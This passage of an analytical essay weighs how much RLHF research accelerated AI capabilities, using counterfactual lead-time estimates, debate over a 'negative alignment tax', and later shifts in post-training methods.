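Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that most work in science and engineering has this kind of effect. He said he had always expected RLHF to arrive eventually and had wanted it early so that researchers could move on to harder alignment problems. This answers the dilemma, but it commits him to counting the downsides of RLHF's early arrival too, because products would also have benefited from a two-year head start if it was long enough to benefit safety research.

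How much a technique adds depends on when someone else would have found it. Suppose software progress is tenfold a year and a new technique has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 3.2, which equals six months of software progress. If a rival would have found it a year later, models are six months ahead for that year, and then the lead disappears. Only what the lead made possible in the meantime lasts. If better products raise investment by 3% during that year, and progress rises in proportion, the lasting gain is 3% of twelve months, or about 11 days.

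| Situation | Lead while it lasts | Length of lead | Lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, rival needs one year | 6 months | 12 months | 11 days |
| Substitute worth 4 of the 6 months, rival needs one year | 2 months | 12 months | 4 days |
| No substitute, rival needs two years | 6 months | 24 months | 22 days |

The middle row is based on the assumption that a lead one-third as large attracts one-third as much extra investment. All three rows leave out follow-up inventions, which would make the acceleration larger if the early technique led researchers to them sooner. They also leave out how much the field would have caught up later without the technique, which would make the acceleration smaller. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed their mistake. He thought this would cancel most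 of the benefit of a delay.

The lasting acceleration is much smaller than the technique's contribution in every row. RLHF research could therefore have given a user in 2022 a far better assistant even if it brought later AI systems forward by only days. The lasting acceleration is the right measure for someone worried about when dangerous systems will arrive, while the temporary lead matters more to someone interested in what people gained from the products.

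Counterfactual effects also don't have to add up to the total. As one commenter pointed out, if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole company. If ChatGPT needed a strong base model, human feedback and a simple interface, the people responsible for each could truthfully say that ChatGPT would have failed without them. Habryka, who credits RLHF, and Christiano, who credits the interface, could therefore both be right, as long as nobody adds the two effects together.

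### What wide adoption proves

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues from what companies do now rather than from the history of ChatGPT. It says that every major lab has adopted RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment, and takes this as evidence that RLHF makes models more capable.

Adoption is good evidence that RLHF is worth its cost to the companies. It is little evidence of how large the benefit is, since RLHF took so little compute that a company would use it even for a small improvement. Adoption also doesn't show that there was no good alternative, because every competitor would still choose RLHF if it were only slightly better than imitation.

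The benefit can also be financial. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment tax by its effect on a company's profits over the next 3–12 months, and calls the opposite case a "windfall". By that definition, a technique that prevents embarrassing answers can pay for itself without making a model better at mathematics or code. DeepSeek's limited use of preference rewards in R1 fits this description.

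Several commenters raised related objections to the post. One argued that many methods can serve either purpose, so a capability gain may come from how a developer uses a method and not from its role in alignment. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, the company behind the post, accepted this for some methods but not for RLHF. Another commenter noted that "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing when GPT-4 is compared with a base model that ignores instructions. On this view, the test for an alignment tax is whether the tuned model has lost great skill that the base model sometimes shows. Pass@k results and the narrower range of ideas in tuned models' stories come closer to such a test than adoption does.

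Another objection was that alignment spending is still a tax, even if it improves the model, when the lab could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. The post's defenders answered that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. That is probably true of early RLHF for following instructions, given how little it cost, but the fact that labs adopted a technique doesn't show that it was the cheapest option. The post also cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of reasoning helps both safety and capability. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using such rewards in o1, so the post was assuming that it had.

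RLHF's widespread use today is also weak evidence that the gains depended on it. After ChatGPT succeeded, competitors had good reason to copy its published method instead of testing alternatives. They would have done so whether RLHF was indispensable or just the first method that worked.

### Judgments since 2025

Later assessments have not settled the dispute. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, sides with the critics and argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. One of his reasons is that developers can easily reuse the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones. This supports the claim that alignment work speeds progress, but it does not show how much sooner the capabilities arrive. An easily reused technique could change the date very little if others were about to invent it.

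Lambert judges that RLHF made ChatGPT's success possible, which sounds close to Habryka's view. That judgment is still compatible with Christiano's belief that a similar chatbot would soon have appeared, because another technique might have worked too.

Changes in training methods make the early head start less important for current models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes InstructGPT's recipe as the standard one in 2022–2023. By 2024, open recipes combined instruction tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards, while closed ones used many stages of RLHF. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, and in 2026 some developers began training many specialist models and distilling them into one. Lambert and Timbers judge that recipes changed more in the last year than in the previous three. A company that had discovered RLHF a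 year or two late would have had to catch up by 2024, but it would now be working mainly on methods that were new to everyone.

Safety-minded people may have contributed more to AI's capability gains than their techniques did. Christiano considered their involvement in training language models a better argument than RLHF that they had done harm. That argument covers researchers who helped build larger models because they wanted safety-conscious people at the frontier. Their influence would remain even if RLHF had been fully replaceable. It is also harder to estimate, because the transformer came from Google researchers with no connection to alignment, and OpenAI's first generative pretraining came from Radford's work on language models, which also had no safety purpose.
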